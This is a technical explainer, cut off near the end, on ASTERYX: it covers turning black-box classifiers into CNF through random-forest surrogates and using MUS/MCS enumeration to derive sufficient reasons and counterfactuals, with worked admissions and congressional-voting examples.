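# Sufficient Reasons and Counterfactuals for Black-Box Models by Logical Encoding

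## What do sufficient reasons, counterfactuals and attribution scores tell about a prediction?

A machine-learning classifier sorts cases into classes, for example loan applications into granted or refused, or handwritten digits into zero to nine. Training fits the sorting rule to past cases, and when the result is a large neural network, even the people who trained it cannot easily tell why it classified a particular case as it did. Explainable AI tries to account for such predictions. Some of its methods give each feature of the case a number for its influence, while others return logical statements about which features fixed the outcome and which changes would have reversed it. Most earlier logical methods started from a full description of the model's inner workings. *ASTERYX* (Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to get such statements from a model that one can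 only query.

A refused application shows what a person might want from an explanation. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) uses a toy classifier that decides university admission from four yes-or-no features: whether the applicant has work experience, is applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and met the expected grade average. The classifier computes a probability and admits the applicant if it is at least 0.5. One applicant has work experience and is applying for the first time, but failed the exam and fell short on grades. The classifier refuses this applicant because the probability is only 0.2552.

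The failed exam and the poor grades together are a sufficient reason for that refusal, because anyone with both is turned down, whatever the rest of the file contains. Counterfactuals show what would have to change. Either a pass in the exam, which raises the probability to 0.5642, or better grades, which raise it to 0.9890, would be enough. An attribution score measures how much each feature counted. The two probabilities suggest that grades weigh more than the exam, but calculating each feature's share requires a rule for dividing the credit, and there is more than one such rule.

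### The definitions, on a function of three variables

A trained model is treated as a black box when someone feeds it inputs and reads its predictions without using what happens in between. An explanation method is model-agnostic if it needs only those inputs and predictions, whatever the kind of model. The instance is the single input whose prediction one wants to explain, such as the applicant's file above.

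Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, illustrate the logical notions with a classifier small enough to check by hand. It has three binary features and predicts 1 exactly when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or x₃ is 1:

κ(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃

| Input x₁x₂x₃ | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction κ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

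The instance is v = (1, 0, 0), and the prediction is 0.

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of the instance's feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. In symbols, a set S of features suffices if

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S) → κ(x) = κ(v),

and it is a sufficient reason if no smaller set inside S does the same. For the instance (1, 0, 0), the values x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0 suffice. Only two inputs share them, 000 and 100, and both get class 0. Neither value will do alone. With x₃ = 0 but x₂ free, the input 110 gets class 1; with x₂ = 0 but x₃ free, so does 101. Any set that leaves out x₂ or x₃ fails on one of those same two inputs, so {x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0} is the only sufficient reason.

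A counterfactual is a minimal change to the instance that alters the prediction. Here the quantifier is "some" instead of "all". A set C of features allows a change of class if

∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i outside C) ∧ κ(x) ≠ κ(v),

and again the definition keeps only the sets that contain no smaller one. Flipping x₂ gives 110 and class 1. Flipping x₃ gives 101 and class 1. Flipping x₁ gives 000, still class 0. So there are two counterfactuals, each a single flip. Because the features are binary, to name the features in C is already to name the change: minimality rules out a set in which one of the features could have stayed as it was.

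The feature x₁ occurs in no explanation of either sort. That does not make it idle. Flipping x₂ works only while x₁ stays at 1, as Ignatiev and colleagues point out, whereas flipping x₃ works for any values of x₁ and x₂. A counterfactual holds with the rest of the instance frozen, and an applicant who follows the advice while something else in the file gets worse may meet a second refusal. (A Shapley value, the score behind SHAP, need not leave x₁ at zero here.)

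"Minimal" means that nothing can be left out, which is not the same as "shortest". The same function also assigns class 0 to the instance (0, 0, 0). Flipping x₃ alone changes the class, and so does flipping x₁ and x₂ together, but flipping only one of those two does not. Both {x₃} and {x₁, x₂} therefore count as counterfactuals, although the second takes twice as many changes. Counterfactuals in the philosophical tradition of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis are stricter, since "if A had been so, B would have been so" is true when B holds in all the worlds closest to ours in which A holds. Ignatiev and colleagues measure closeness by the number of differing features, and by that measure only flipping x₃ leads from (0, 0, 0) to a closest input of the other class. The looser definition is useful in practice because a person may prefer two easy changes to one hard one.

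A prediction can also have several sufficient reasons. In the admissions example, the refusal of an applicant with none of the four merits has five, each a pair of missing merits, such as no work experience and poor grades. The admission of an applicant with all four merits has three sufficient reasons, one with two features and two with three features each.

Whether a person needs a sufficient reason or a counterfactual depends on what they want to know. Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) treats an explanation as the answer to a why-question and argues that why-questions are contrastive, so people who ask why an application failed usually mean why it failed rather than succeeded. A counterfactual closely fits that kind of question. A sufficient reason is better for someone checking the decision itself, such as an auditor, because it applies to every other file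 with the same few entries.

### Scores: LIME and SHAP

Attribution scores describe how much each feature counted towards a prediction. Boumazouza and colleagues compare their approach with two attribution methods, both of which are model-agnostic, at least in their general form.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The method makes many variants of the instance by switching off randomly chosen parts, such as words in a text, and runs the black box on each variant. Variants close to the instance get a large weight and distant ones a small weight. LIME then fits a linear function to the predictions, using a limited number of features and keeping the weighted sum of squared errors low. The coefficients of this function are the scores. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient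 has flu; sneezing and headache get positive scores, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one. Ribeiro and colleagues ask only for local fidelity, meaning that the linear function should approximate the black box near the instance. They concede that there may be no such linear function if the black box is highly non-linear even there. The small function κ illustrates the problem. Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 changes the outcome only when x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, but a linear function has a single coefficient for x₂.

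SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses the Shapley value of cooperative game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, and the payoff is the distance between the model's average prediction, called the base value, and its prediction for the instance. Suppose one learns the instance's feature values one at a time. Each new value moves the expected prediction, and SHAP credits the move to the feature just learned. The size of a move depends on what one knew before, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. The scores φᵢ and the base value φ₀ then add up exactly to the prediction:

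f(v) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ

Lundberg and Lee show that only one scoring method satisfies this equation and two further conditions: a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Exact values are hard to compute, so users mostly rely on approximations. One approximation uses a sample of the orders. Another, Kernel SHAP, fits a linear model as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

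Boumazouza and colleagues argue that a refused applicant cannot easily work out from such scores what to change. A high score for grades and a middling one for the exam would indeed not reveal that either change alone gets the applicant in. But the logical explanations lose information too. In the admissions example, the sufficient reason and the two counterfactuals treat the exam and the grades alike, although one change barely clears the threshold and the other clears it by a wide margin. This is because these explanations depend only on the predicted class, not on what the model computed to reach it.

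### Formulas and satisfiability

To show that a set of feature values is sufficient for a prediction, one has to rule out every exception, meaning any input that has those values but gets a different prediction. With three binary features, a table of all eight inputs is enough. Sixteen binary features give 65,536 inputs, which a computer can still check one by one. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, the format in one of the ASTERYX experiments, has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, which is too many to list. Instead, one can describe the model by a formula and use a program to search for an exception.

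The formulas belong to propositional logic. A propositional variable stands for something that is either true or false, such as "x₂ equals 1", and a formula combines variables with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). A literal is a variable or its negation. A clause is a disjunction of literals, true as soon as one of them is true. A formula in conjunctive normal form, or CNF, is a conjunction of clauses, so that all of them have to be true together. The function κ fits into two clauses:

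(x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃)

A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is called the Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT), and a program that does this is a SAT solver. No known algorithm is fast on every formula, but solvers have become good at the formulas that arise in practice. According to Boumazouza and colleagues, they can handle problems with several million clauses and variables.

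Testing a candidate for a sufficient reason is now one call to a solver. To test x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0, add them to the formula as two further clauses:

(x₁ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃

With x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0, the clause x₂ ∨ x₃ is false, so the formula is unsatisfiable and no input with those two values gets class 1. Without ¬x₂, the solver finds the assignment x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0, which proves that x₃ = 0 alone does not suffice. This assignment is also the input that one of the two counterfactuals leads to, so the same search can serve both kinds of explanation.

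### Where the approach comes from

The underlying idea, the prime implicant, is much older than its use on classifiers. A prime implicant of a formula is a conjunction of literals that makes the formula true, but no longer does so if any literal is dropped. Shih and colleagues applied the idea to Bayesian network classifiers, which weigh features by their probabilities. They compile such a classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that one follows from the top, taking one branch per feature, until it ends in "yes" or "no". The diagram agrees with the classifier on every input, and an algorithm can extract from it the prime implicants that match the instance. Shih and colleagues tried this on a classifier that guesses the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. For one Republican, the shortest explanation needed nine of the 16 votes, which shows that a minimal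 reason can still be long. Compilation is NP-hard even for the simplest Bayesian classifiers, the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features, and the compilers that Shih and colleagues describe handle only Bayesian networks.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, skipped the compilation. They wrote the model as a set of constraints and dropped the instance's feature values one by one, using a solver each time to check whether the prediction still followed from the remaining values. They applied the method to neural networks and called it model-agnostic because it works with any model that can be expressed as constraints. It is not model-agnostic in the sense used above, because writing down a network's constraints requires its weights.

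These papers use several names for the same things. The name "sufficient reason" comes from Darwiche and Hirth's *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020). Shih and colleagues call it a PI-explanation, after the prime implicant, and it is called an abductive explanation, or AXp, in the line of work that Ignatiev and his co-authors began. A contrastive explanation, or CXp, is a minimal set of features for which some change of value alters the prediction. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines the term formally, though some authors prefer "necessary reason". With binary features, a CXp amounts to what ASTERYX calls a counterfactual.

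The same 2020 paper calls methods that reason about the model itself "rigorous" and model-agnostic ones such as LIME "heuristic", because the latter offer no formal guarantee about the model. ASTERYX, published a year later, does not fit neatly into either category. Boumazouza and colleagues saw dependence on particular types of model as the main limitation of earlier symbolic methods. (Anchors, a black-box method from 2018, had already come close to overcoming it with rules that hold with high probability.) ASTERYX can use a direct translation of the model into CNF where one exists and stays manageable, but it then depends on the type of model, as earlier methods did. Otherwise it trains a random forest to imitate the black box around the instance and turns this surrogate into a formula. The solver's sufficient reasons and counterfactuals are then provably correct for the forest but not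 for the black box, where their value depends on how closely the forest imitates it.

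## How is a black-box model turned into a logical formula?

ASTERYX starts from a black box f, an instance x and a number r, called the radius. All features are binary, and the distance between two inputs is the number of features in which they differ. Boumazouza and colleagues then proceed in four steps:

1. Collect inputs that differ from x in at most r features. If a data set is available, sample them from it; otherwise create them by altering x.
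2. Query the black box on each of these inputs xᵢ and record its prediction f(xᵢ).
3. Train a random forest on the pairs (xᵢ, f(xᵢ)).
4. Write the forest as a formula in CNF.

A random forest is a set of decision trees that classify by majority vote. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the data and considers a random subset of the features at each branching, so the trees differ. Here the training labels are the black box's predictions rather than the true classes. If the black box misclassifies a neighbour of x, the forest should learn that mistake too.

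The radius determines how much of the black box the forest has to imitate. For black-and-white images of digits, which have 784 pixels, Boumazouza and colleagues report results for a radius of 250. A neighbour could therefore differ from the instance in almost a third of its pixels, and each image had about 200 neighbours on average. For three smaller data sets, they set the radius to the number of features, so every input counts as a neighbour and the forest imitates the black box across the whole data set. If the radius is very small, the black box may assign class 0 to all the sampled neighbours. Each tree then shrinks to a single leaf, and the forest predicts 0 everywhere. Such a forest has no counterfactuals, and its only sufficient reason is the empty set.

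### Why a forest, and when no surrogate is needed

The surrogate must imitate the black box closely and yield a formula that a solver can handle. A linear function like LIME's cannot reproduce κ = (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃, but a decision tree can. The tree tests x₃ first and predicts 1 if x₃ = 1; otherwise it tests x₁ and, if x₁ = 1, also x₂. Trees also translate easily into clauses. A single tree would give the shortest formula, but single trees tend to overfit, meaning they fit accidental patterns in their training data. *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives this as the reason for combining several trees. Boumazouza and colleagues chose forests as a compromise between accuracy and formula size. In their experiments, the forests generally imitated the black box with about 95% accuracy, and the formulas had a few thousand variables.

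Some models, such as binarized neural networks, translate directly into a formula and need no surrogate. The weights and activations of a binarized network take only two values when the network runs, so a neuron switches on if enough of its inputs match its weights. This is a counting condition, which can be translated into CNF by known methods. Narodytska and others used such a translation in 2018 to verify properties of these networks. Boumazouza and colleagues also name naive Bayesian classifiers, which treat the features as independent within each class, and latent-tree Bayesian classifiers, which add hidden variables arranged in a tree. The digit classifiers in the ASTERYX experiments were binarized networks, but Boumazouza and colleagues explained them using forests as surrogates, as if only their predictions were available.

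### The voting example

Boumazouza and colleagues illustrate the method by predicting the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes, a task Shih and colleagues had also used. Class 1 means Republican and class 0 means Democrat. The black box is a neural network with 95.74% accuracy. The table shows the instance, with 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no.

| Feature | Vote on | Value | Feature | Vote on | Value |
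|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | handicapped infants | 1 | X₉ | MX missile | 1 |
| X₂ | water project cost sharing | 1 | X₁₀ | immigration | 0 |
| X₃ | adoption of the budget resolution | 1 | X₁₁ | synfuels corporation cutback | 0 |
| X₄ | physician fee freeze | 0 | X₁₂ | education spending | 0 |
| X₅ | El Salvador aid | 0 | X₁₃ | superfund right to sue | 0 |
| X₆ | religious groups in schools | 0 | X₁₄ | crime | 1 |
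| X₇ | anti-satellite test ban | 1 | X₁₅ | duty-free exports | 0 |
| X₈ | aid to Nicaraguan contras | 1 | X₁₆ | export administration act, South Africa | 1 |

The network classifies this member as a Democrat. Boumazouza and colleagues trained a forest of only three trees on the neighbourhood of the instance, and it reached an accuracy of 91.66% there. Writing yᵢ for the output of tree i, and simplifying a little, the three trees are:

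- y₁ = X₅ ∧ (¬X₁₅ ∨ X₄)
- y₂ = X₄ ∧ (¬X₁₁ ∨ X₁₆)
- y₃ = X₁₄ ∧ X₅ if X₉ = 0, and X₁₂ ∧ ¬X₁₁ if X₉ = 1

The first tree, for example, classifies a member as Republican if the member supported aid to El Salvador and either opposed duty-free exports or supported the freeze on physicians' fees.

All three trees vote 0 at the instance, the first because X₅ = 0 and the second because X₄ = 0. When X₉ = 1, as it is here, the third tree's vote depends on X₁₂ and X₁₁, and it is 0 because X₁₂ = 0. Only eight of the 16 features occur in the forest. The other eight, such as the vote on immigration, cannot appear in any explanation drawn from it, even if the neural network uses them.

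### From a tree to clauses

Every input follows exactly one path through a decision tree, from the first test to a leaf that holds a class. The tree therefore outputs 1 exactly when the input follows none of the paths that end in 0. Each path is a conjunction of literals, so its negation is a clause. Joining the negations of all the paths to 0 with "and" gives a CNF directly.

The first tree of the example has two such paths. One consists of the single condition X₅ = 0, and its negation is the clause X₅. The other has the conditions X₅ = 1, X₁₅ = 1 and X₄ = 0, which become ¬X₅ ∨ ¬X₁₅ ∨ X₄. Together they give

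X₅ ∧ (¬X₅ ∨ ¬X₁₅ ∨ X₄).

The first clause already requires X₅ to be true, so ¬X₅ in the second has no effect, and dropping it leaves the shorter version listed above. The third tree has four paths to a 0 and so gets four clauses:

(X₉ ∨ X₁₄) ∧ (X₉ ∨ ¬X₁₄ ∨ X₅) ∧ (¬X₉ ∨ X₁₂) ∧ (¬X₉ ∨ ¬X₁₂ ∨ ¬X₁₁)

In general, encoding a tree takes one clause for each leaf labeled 0, and each clause has at most as many literals as the tree has levels of tests.

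### From trees to a forest

The forest outputs 1 if at least t of its m trees do. With y for the output of the forest, the rule is

y ⇔ y₁ + y₂ + … + yₘ ≥ t.

A condition of this kind, which requires a minimum number of variables to be true, is called a cardinality constraint. For three trees and a majority of two, it says that among any two trees at least one votes 1:

(y₁ ∨ y₂) ∧ (y₁ ∨ y₃) ∧ (y₂ ∨ y₃)

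One could replace y₁, y₂ and y₃ with the formulas of the trees and multiply everything out until only clauses over the features remain. This gives 20 clauses in the example, but more than 13 billion for ten trees that each have 20 leaves holding a 0, with a threshold of five votes.

The Tseitin transformation avoids this by keeping the names. It introduces a new variable for each part of a formula and adds clauses that force the variable to have the same truth value as that part. Such variables are called auxiliary, because they stand for intermediate results and not for features. For the first tree, y₁ ⇔ X₅ ∧ (¬X₁₅ ∨ X₄) becomes four clauses:

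(¬y₁ ∨ X₅) ∧ (¬y₁ ∨ ¬X₁₅ ∨ X₄) ∧ (y₁ ∨ ¬X₅ ∨ X₁₅) ∧ (y₁ ∨ ¬X₅ ∨ ¬X₄)

The first two ensure that y₁ is true only if the tree outputs 1, and the last two that it is true whenever the tree outputs 1. Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2022) note in their shorter account of the method, *A Model-Agnostic SAT-based approach for Symbolic Explanation Enumeration*, that the result grows only linearly with the size of the original formula.

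The vote itself also needs auxiliary variables once there are many trees. Without them, a CNF for a majority grows exponentially with the number of voters, a known result that Ji and Darwiche (2026), in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, recall. With 100 trees and a threshold of 50, it would take about 10²⁹ clauses. One remedy is a running count. Let s(i, j) mean that at least j of the first i trees vote 1. This holds if j of the first i − 1 trees already do, or if j − 1 of them do and tree i adds its vote:

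s(i, j) ⇔ s(i − 1, j) ∨ (yᵢ ∧ s(i − 1, j − 1))

Each such line takes at most four clauses, so 100 trees with a threshold of 50 need at most 5,000 extra variables and 20,000 clauses. Boumazouza and colleagues cite several encodings of cardinality constraints and do not require a particular one.

### What "equivalent" means once there are auxiliary variables

Boumazouza and colleagues require the formula to be equivalent to the classifier, meaning that an input has class 1 if and only if it is a model of the formula (an assignment that makes it true). This definition no longer strictly fits after the Tseitin transformation, because an input assigns values only to the features, while the formula also contains the auxiliary variables y₁, y₂, y₃ and y. Ji and Darwiche point out that such an encoding can be false for an input of the encoded class if the auxiliary variables have the wrong values.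 For example, if a member has X₄ = 1, X₅ = 1, X₁₁ = 0 and X₁₅ = 0, the first two trees vote 1 and the forest predicts Republican. But an assignment with these values and y₁ = 0 violates the clause y₁ ∨ ¬X₅ ∨ X₁₅.

In their experiments, Boumazouza and colleagues describe the transformed formula as "equisatisfiable" with the original. Two formulas are equisatisfiable if both are satisfiable or neither is. That alone would be too weak, since any two satisfiable formulas are equisatisfiable, even if they have nothing to do with each other. Explanations need the property to hold for every input separately:

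f_S(x) = 1 if and only if the formula remains satisfiable after the features have been fixed to the values in x.

Here f_S is the surrogate. The encoding above has this property because its clauses define each auxiliary variable in both directions. Once the features have values, y₁, y₂, y₃ and y can each take exactly one value.

The property also requires the formula to assert that the output is 1, using a clause that consists of y alone. The definitions of the trees and of the vote can be satisfied for every input, since y simply becomes 1 for a Republican and 0 for a Democrat. With these definitions alone, a solver would find no contradiction to explain. Boumazouza and colleagues describe the formula as the conjunction of the trees and the voting rule and do not list this clause separately, but their definition of equivalence requires it. Izza and Marques-Silva explicitly include a constraint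 that the predicted class must *not* win, and an explanation shows why the instance makes this impossible.

The complete formula for the voting example has 12 variables, eight for the features that occur and four auxiliary ones. It has 21 clauses: 14 for the trees, six for the vote and the clause y. Adding the instance leads to a contradiction in a few steps:

- X₅ = 0 and the clause ¬y₁ ∨ X₅ force y₁ = 0.
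- X₄ = 0 and the clause ¬y₂ ∨ X₄ force y₂ = 0.
- With y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0, the clause ¬y ∨ y₁ ∨ y₂ forces y = 0, while the last clause demands y = 1.

The values of X₄ and X₅ were enough to produce the contradiction without the third tree. In logical terms, this contradiction corresponds to the prediction "Democrat".

The same method works for an instance with class 1, for which Boumazouza and colleagues advise using the negation of the formula. When the formula has auxiliary variables, this has to mean replacing the clause y with ¬y and keeping the definitions. Otherwise, a solver could satisfy the negated formula by violating a definition, whatever the forest predicts.

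Ji and Darwiche use no auxiliary variables. They build a circuit of "and" and "or" gates over the features alone that is true for exactly the inputs in a class. To count the votes, they use a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that moves all the 1s ahead of all the 0s. If there are eight trees, the fourth output is 1 exactly when at least four trees vote 1. This method avoids the exponential growth because it produces a circuit rather than a CNF. To list explanations efficiently, Ji and Darwiche still have to convert the circuit into a more convenient form, and they describe this route as more computationally demanding than giving a solver an encoding with auxiliary variables.

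### Ties among an even number of trees

The formula and the forest agree only if they treat ties the same way. Boumazouza and colleagues usually set the threshold t to m/2. With three trees this is 1.5, so class 1 needs two votes and no tie can occur. Their experiments used ten trees, so t = 5. An input with five votes for each class then satisfies the formula and counts as class 1, whatever the forest predicts. The paper does not specify how its forests resolve ties.

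There is no common convention for tied votes. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) defines a majority explanation as requiring ⌊m/2⌋ + 1 of m trees to agree, which would be six out of ten. *Optimal Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers* (Kalman and Moscovich, 2026) assumes that a tie counts as negative. Izza and Marques-Silva give a tie to whichever class comes first in a fixed order. In their formula, a class that comes before the predicted class in this order can beat it by equalling its votes, while a later class needs more votes. Ji and Darwiche let a tied input belong to both classes.

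Suppose that the forest assigns ties to class 0 while the formula counts them as class 1. A change that raises the votes for class 1 from four to five, a tie, then satisfies the formula, so the solver reports it as a counterfactual even though the forest still predicts 0. This may well happen often, because a minimal change need not go past the threshold. Sufficient reasons for class 0 would still be correct, since they rule out five votes as well as six, but they might contain more features than necessary. If the instance itself is tied, the solver finds no contradiction and therefore no explanation.

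The opposite mismatch is worse for sufficient reasons. If the formula requires six votes for class 1 but the forest predicts 1 with five, a set of feature values can appear sufficient for class 0 even though some inputs with those values produce a tie and get class 1. Choosing t to match the forest's rule prevents both problems. Using an odd number of trees also prevents them, since two classes then cannot tie.

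### Forests that average probabilities

The cardinality constraint assumes that each tree casts one full vote, but not all software works this way. According to its documentation, scikit-learn, a widely used Python machine-learning library, averages the trees' probabilities "instead of letting each classifier vote for a single class". A tree's probability for a class is the share of training samples with that class in the leaf the input reaches, according to the library's mailing-list thread *random forests and multil-class probability*.

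Majority voting and averaging probabilities can give different predictions. If three trees give class 1 probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, class 1 wins the vote by two to one. But the average is 0.43, so scikit-learn predicts class 0. A formula based on counting votes would then describe a different classifier from the one the software runs.

The difference vanishes if every leaf contains training samples of only one class, because all the probabilities are then 0 or 1 and averaging amounts to counting. Mueller (2017) remarks on the same mailing list, in *Random forest prediction probability value is limited to a single decimal point*, that this is the normal result when nothing limits the growth of the trees. To check how much the difference matters in practice, Kalman and Moscovich trained 30 forests with scikit-learn's default settings on each of 27 data sets, rounded every tree's probability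 to 0 or 1, and compared the majority vote with the library's own prediction. The predictions agreed in 100% of cases on every data set, to two decimal places. On most of the data sets, nearly all the trees already gave probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. The exception was a data set on sepsis, where only 12.77% of the probabilities were exactly 0 or 1, but more than 90% were below 0.15 or above 0.85, so rounding changed little.

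These results apply to the default settings, under which trees grow until their leaves are pure. A limit on depth can leave mixed leaves. Izza and Marques-Silva used trees with depths between three and eight and modified scikit-learn so that its forests counted votes. ASTERYX allowed a depth of up to 24, which is high for about 200 training samples. Its labels also come from a deterministic black box, so identical samples always have the same label. For the digit images, averaging and counting therefore probably give the same predictions, although Boumazouza and colleagues do not say which software trained their forests.

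Where the leaves are mixed, one can either replace the averaging of probabilities with a vote count, as Izza and Marques-Silva did, or encode the averaging itself. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that an average of probabilities can be rewritten as a weighted vote. The formula must then compare a weighted sum with a threshold instead of just counting trees.

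## How does a solver find sufficient reasons and counterfactuals in the formula?

The formula for the voting forest allows only inputs of class 1, so it contradicts an instance of class 0. A sufficient reason is a smallest part of the instance that contradicts the formula, and a counterfactual is a smallest part whose removal ends the contradiction. Satisfiability researchers had long studied and built tools for both tasks, for example to repair inconsistent knowledge bases. Boumazouza and colleagues expressed the search for explanations in a form that these tools accept.

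### Hard clauses for the model, soft clauses for the instance

That form is Partial Max-SAT, which divides the clauses of a formula into two groups. A solution has to satisfy every hard clause but may violate soft ones. In ASTERYX, the hard clauses encode the model and the soft clauses encode the instance. Each feature value gets a soft clause with a single literal, so X₉ = 1 becomes X₉ and X₄ = 0 becomes ¬X₄. The voting example has 21 hard clauses and these 16 soft ones:

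X₁, X₂, X₃, ¬X₄, ¬X₅, ¬X₆, X₇, X₈, X₉, ¬X₁₀, ¬X₁₁, ¬X₁₂, ¬X₁₃, X₁₄, ¬X₁₅, X₁₆

Together, the soft clauses allow only one input, the instance itself. The hard clauses require an input of class 1, so the whole formula is unsatisfiable if the forest predicts 0 for the instance.

Without the division, a solver could remove a contradiction by deleting clauses that describe the model. The contradiction derived earlier for the voting example uses ¬X₄ and ¬X₅ together with four clauses that describe the forest, one of which is y. The easiest way to remove it would be to delete y, but that would mean no longer asking for class 1, which doesn't help anyone who wants a different prediction.

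Standard Partial Max-SAT is the problem of finding an assignment that satisfies all the hard clauses and as many soft ones as possible. Here the solution would be a shortest counterfactual, an input of class 1 that differs from the instance in as few features as possible. ASTERYX uses the same division into hard and soft clauses but searches for all the minimal explanations, including longer ones.

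### Minimal unsatisfiable subsets and minimal correction subsets

Let H be the set of hard clauses and S the set of soft clauses. A set M of soft clauses is a minimal unsatisfiable subset, or MUS, if

- H ∪ M is unsatisfiable, and
- H ∪ M becomes satisfiable if M loses any one of its clauses.

A set C of soft clauses is a minimal correction subset, or MCS, if

- H ∪ (S \ C) is satisfiable, and
- it becomes unsatisfiable if any one clause of C is put back.

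It is enough to check single clauses, because a satisfiable formula stays satisfiable when it loses more clauses.

Boumazouza and colleagues define an MUS as a minimal set of clauses that becomes satisfiable when any one clause is removed. They leave implicit that the set itself must be unsatisfiable, so their definition, taken literally, also fits the empty set, which has no clause to remove. They also define both terms for the whole formula, although they then count only the soft clauses as part of an explanation. The definitions above make both points explicit.

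### Why these sets are the explanations

Two results connect the sets to the explanations: the MUSes are exactly the sufficient reasons, and the MCSes are exactly the counterfactuals. Boumazouza and colleagues call the first proof straightforward and state the second result without a proof. Both follow from one fact about the encoding. For any set M of soft clauses,

H ∪ M is satisfiable if and only if some input with the feature values in M gets class 1.

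This holds because the encoding, once every feature has a value, is satisfiable exactly when the input gets class 1.

For sufficient reasons, we negate both sides. H ∪ M is unsatisfiable if and only if every input with the values in M gets class 0, which means that these values suffice for the prediction. The minimal sets M that make H ∪ M unsatisfiable (the MUSes) are therefore the minimal sets that suffice for the prediction, which are the sufficient reasons.

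For counterfactuals, the same fact applies to the soft clauses outside C, so H ∪ (S \ C) is satisfiable if and only if some input of class 1 agrees with the instance on every feature outside C. An MCS is therefore a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction, which is the definition of a contrastive explanation. So far, the argument works for features with any number of values.

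The last step, from a contrastive explanation to a counterfactual, requires binary features. Let C be an MCS and z an input of class 1 that agrees with the instance outside C. Then z must differ from the instance on every feature in C. If it agreed on one of them, we could restore that feature's clause and the formula would stay satisfiable, so C would not be minimal. A binary feature has only one other value, so z is the instance with all the features in C flipped. Conversely, suppose that flipping C changes the class but flipping any smaller part of C does not. Then dropping the clauses for C makes the formula satisfiable. If dropping the clauses for a smaller part were enough, some input of class 1 would differ from the instance only within that part. Flipping just the features where they differ would then change the class, which contradicts the assumption, so C is an MCS.

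This step fails when a feature has three values. Suppose a loan model has an employment feature with the values "none", "part-time" and "full-time", and an unemployed applicant would get the loan only with a full-time job. The contrastive explanation identifies employment as the feature to change but does not specify the new value. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) accordingly defines a contrastive explanation by letting its features take arbitrary values.

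### The explanations in the voting example

The three trees of the forest, simplified as before, are:

- y₁ = X₅ ∧ (¬X₁₅ ∨ X₄)
- y₂ = X₄ ∧ (¬X₁₁ ∨ X₁₆)
- y₃ = X₁₄ ∧ X₅ if X₉ = 0, and X₁₂ ∧ ¬X₁₁ if X₉ = 1

The relevant values of the instance are X₄ = 0, X₅ = 0, X₉ = 1, X₁₁ = 0, X₁₂ = 0, X₁₄ = 1, X₁₅ = 0 and X₁₆ = 1. All three trees vote 0, so a counterfactual has to win over two of them. There are three pairs to consider:

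- **Trees 1 and 2.** Tree 1 needs X₅ = 1 and tree 2 needs X₄ = 1. Flipping both is enough.
- **Trees 1 and 3.** Tree 1 again needs X₅ = 1. Tree 3 then votes 1 if either X₁₂ or X₉ flips as well.
- **Trees 2 and 3.** Tree 2 needs X₄ = 1. Tree 3 votes 1 if X₁₂ flips. It also votes 1 if both X₅ and X₉ flip, but X₄ and X₅ were already enough without X₉.

This gives the four counterfactuals that Boumazouza and colleagues list. The table also shows that changing only one of the features involved does not change the class.

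| Features flipped | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₄ | 0 | 1 | 0 | Democrat |
| X₅ | 1 | 0 | 0 | Democrat |
| X₉ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Democrat |
| X₁₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | Democrat |
| X₄, X₁₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Republican |
| X₅, X₁₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | Republican |
| X₅, X₉ | 1 | 0 | 1 | Republican |
| X₄, X₅ | 1 | 1 | 0 | Republican |

According to the last row, the forest would have predicted "Republican" if this member had voted for the freeze on physicians' fees and for aid to El Salvador, with all other votes unchanged. But if X₁₁ and X₁₆ also flip, tree 2 returns to 0 and the prediction is "Democrat" again. Flipping more features can therefore undo a counterfactual, even though removing more soft clauses never restores the contradiction.

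A sufficient reason has to keep the forest from getting two votes for class 1. Holding any two trees at 0 achieves this:

- X₄ = 0 and X₅ = 0 hold trees 1 and 2 at 0.
- X₅ = 0 and X₁₂ = 0 hold trees 1 and 3 at 0. If X₉ = 1, tree 3 fails because of X₁₂, and if X₉ = 0, it fails because of X₅.
- X₄ = 0, X₉ = 1 and X₁₂ = 0 hold trees 2 and 3 at 0. Here X₉ = 1 is necessary, because with X₉ = 0 and X₅ free, tree 3 could vote 1 after all.

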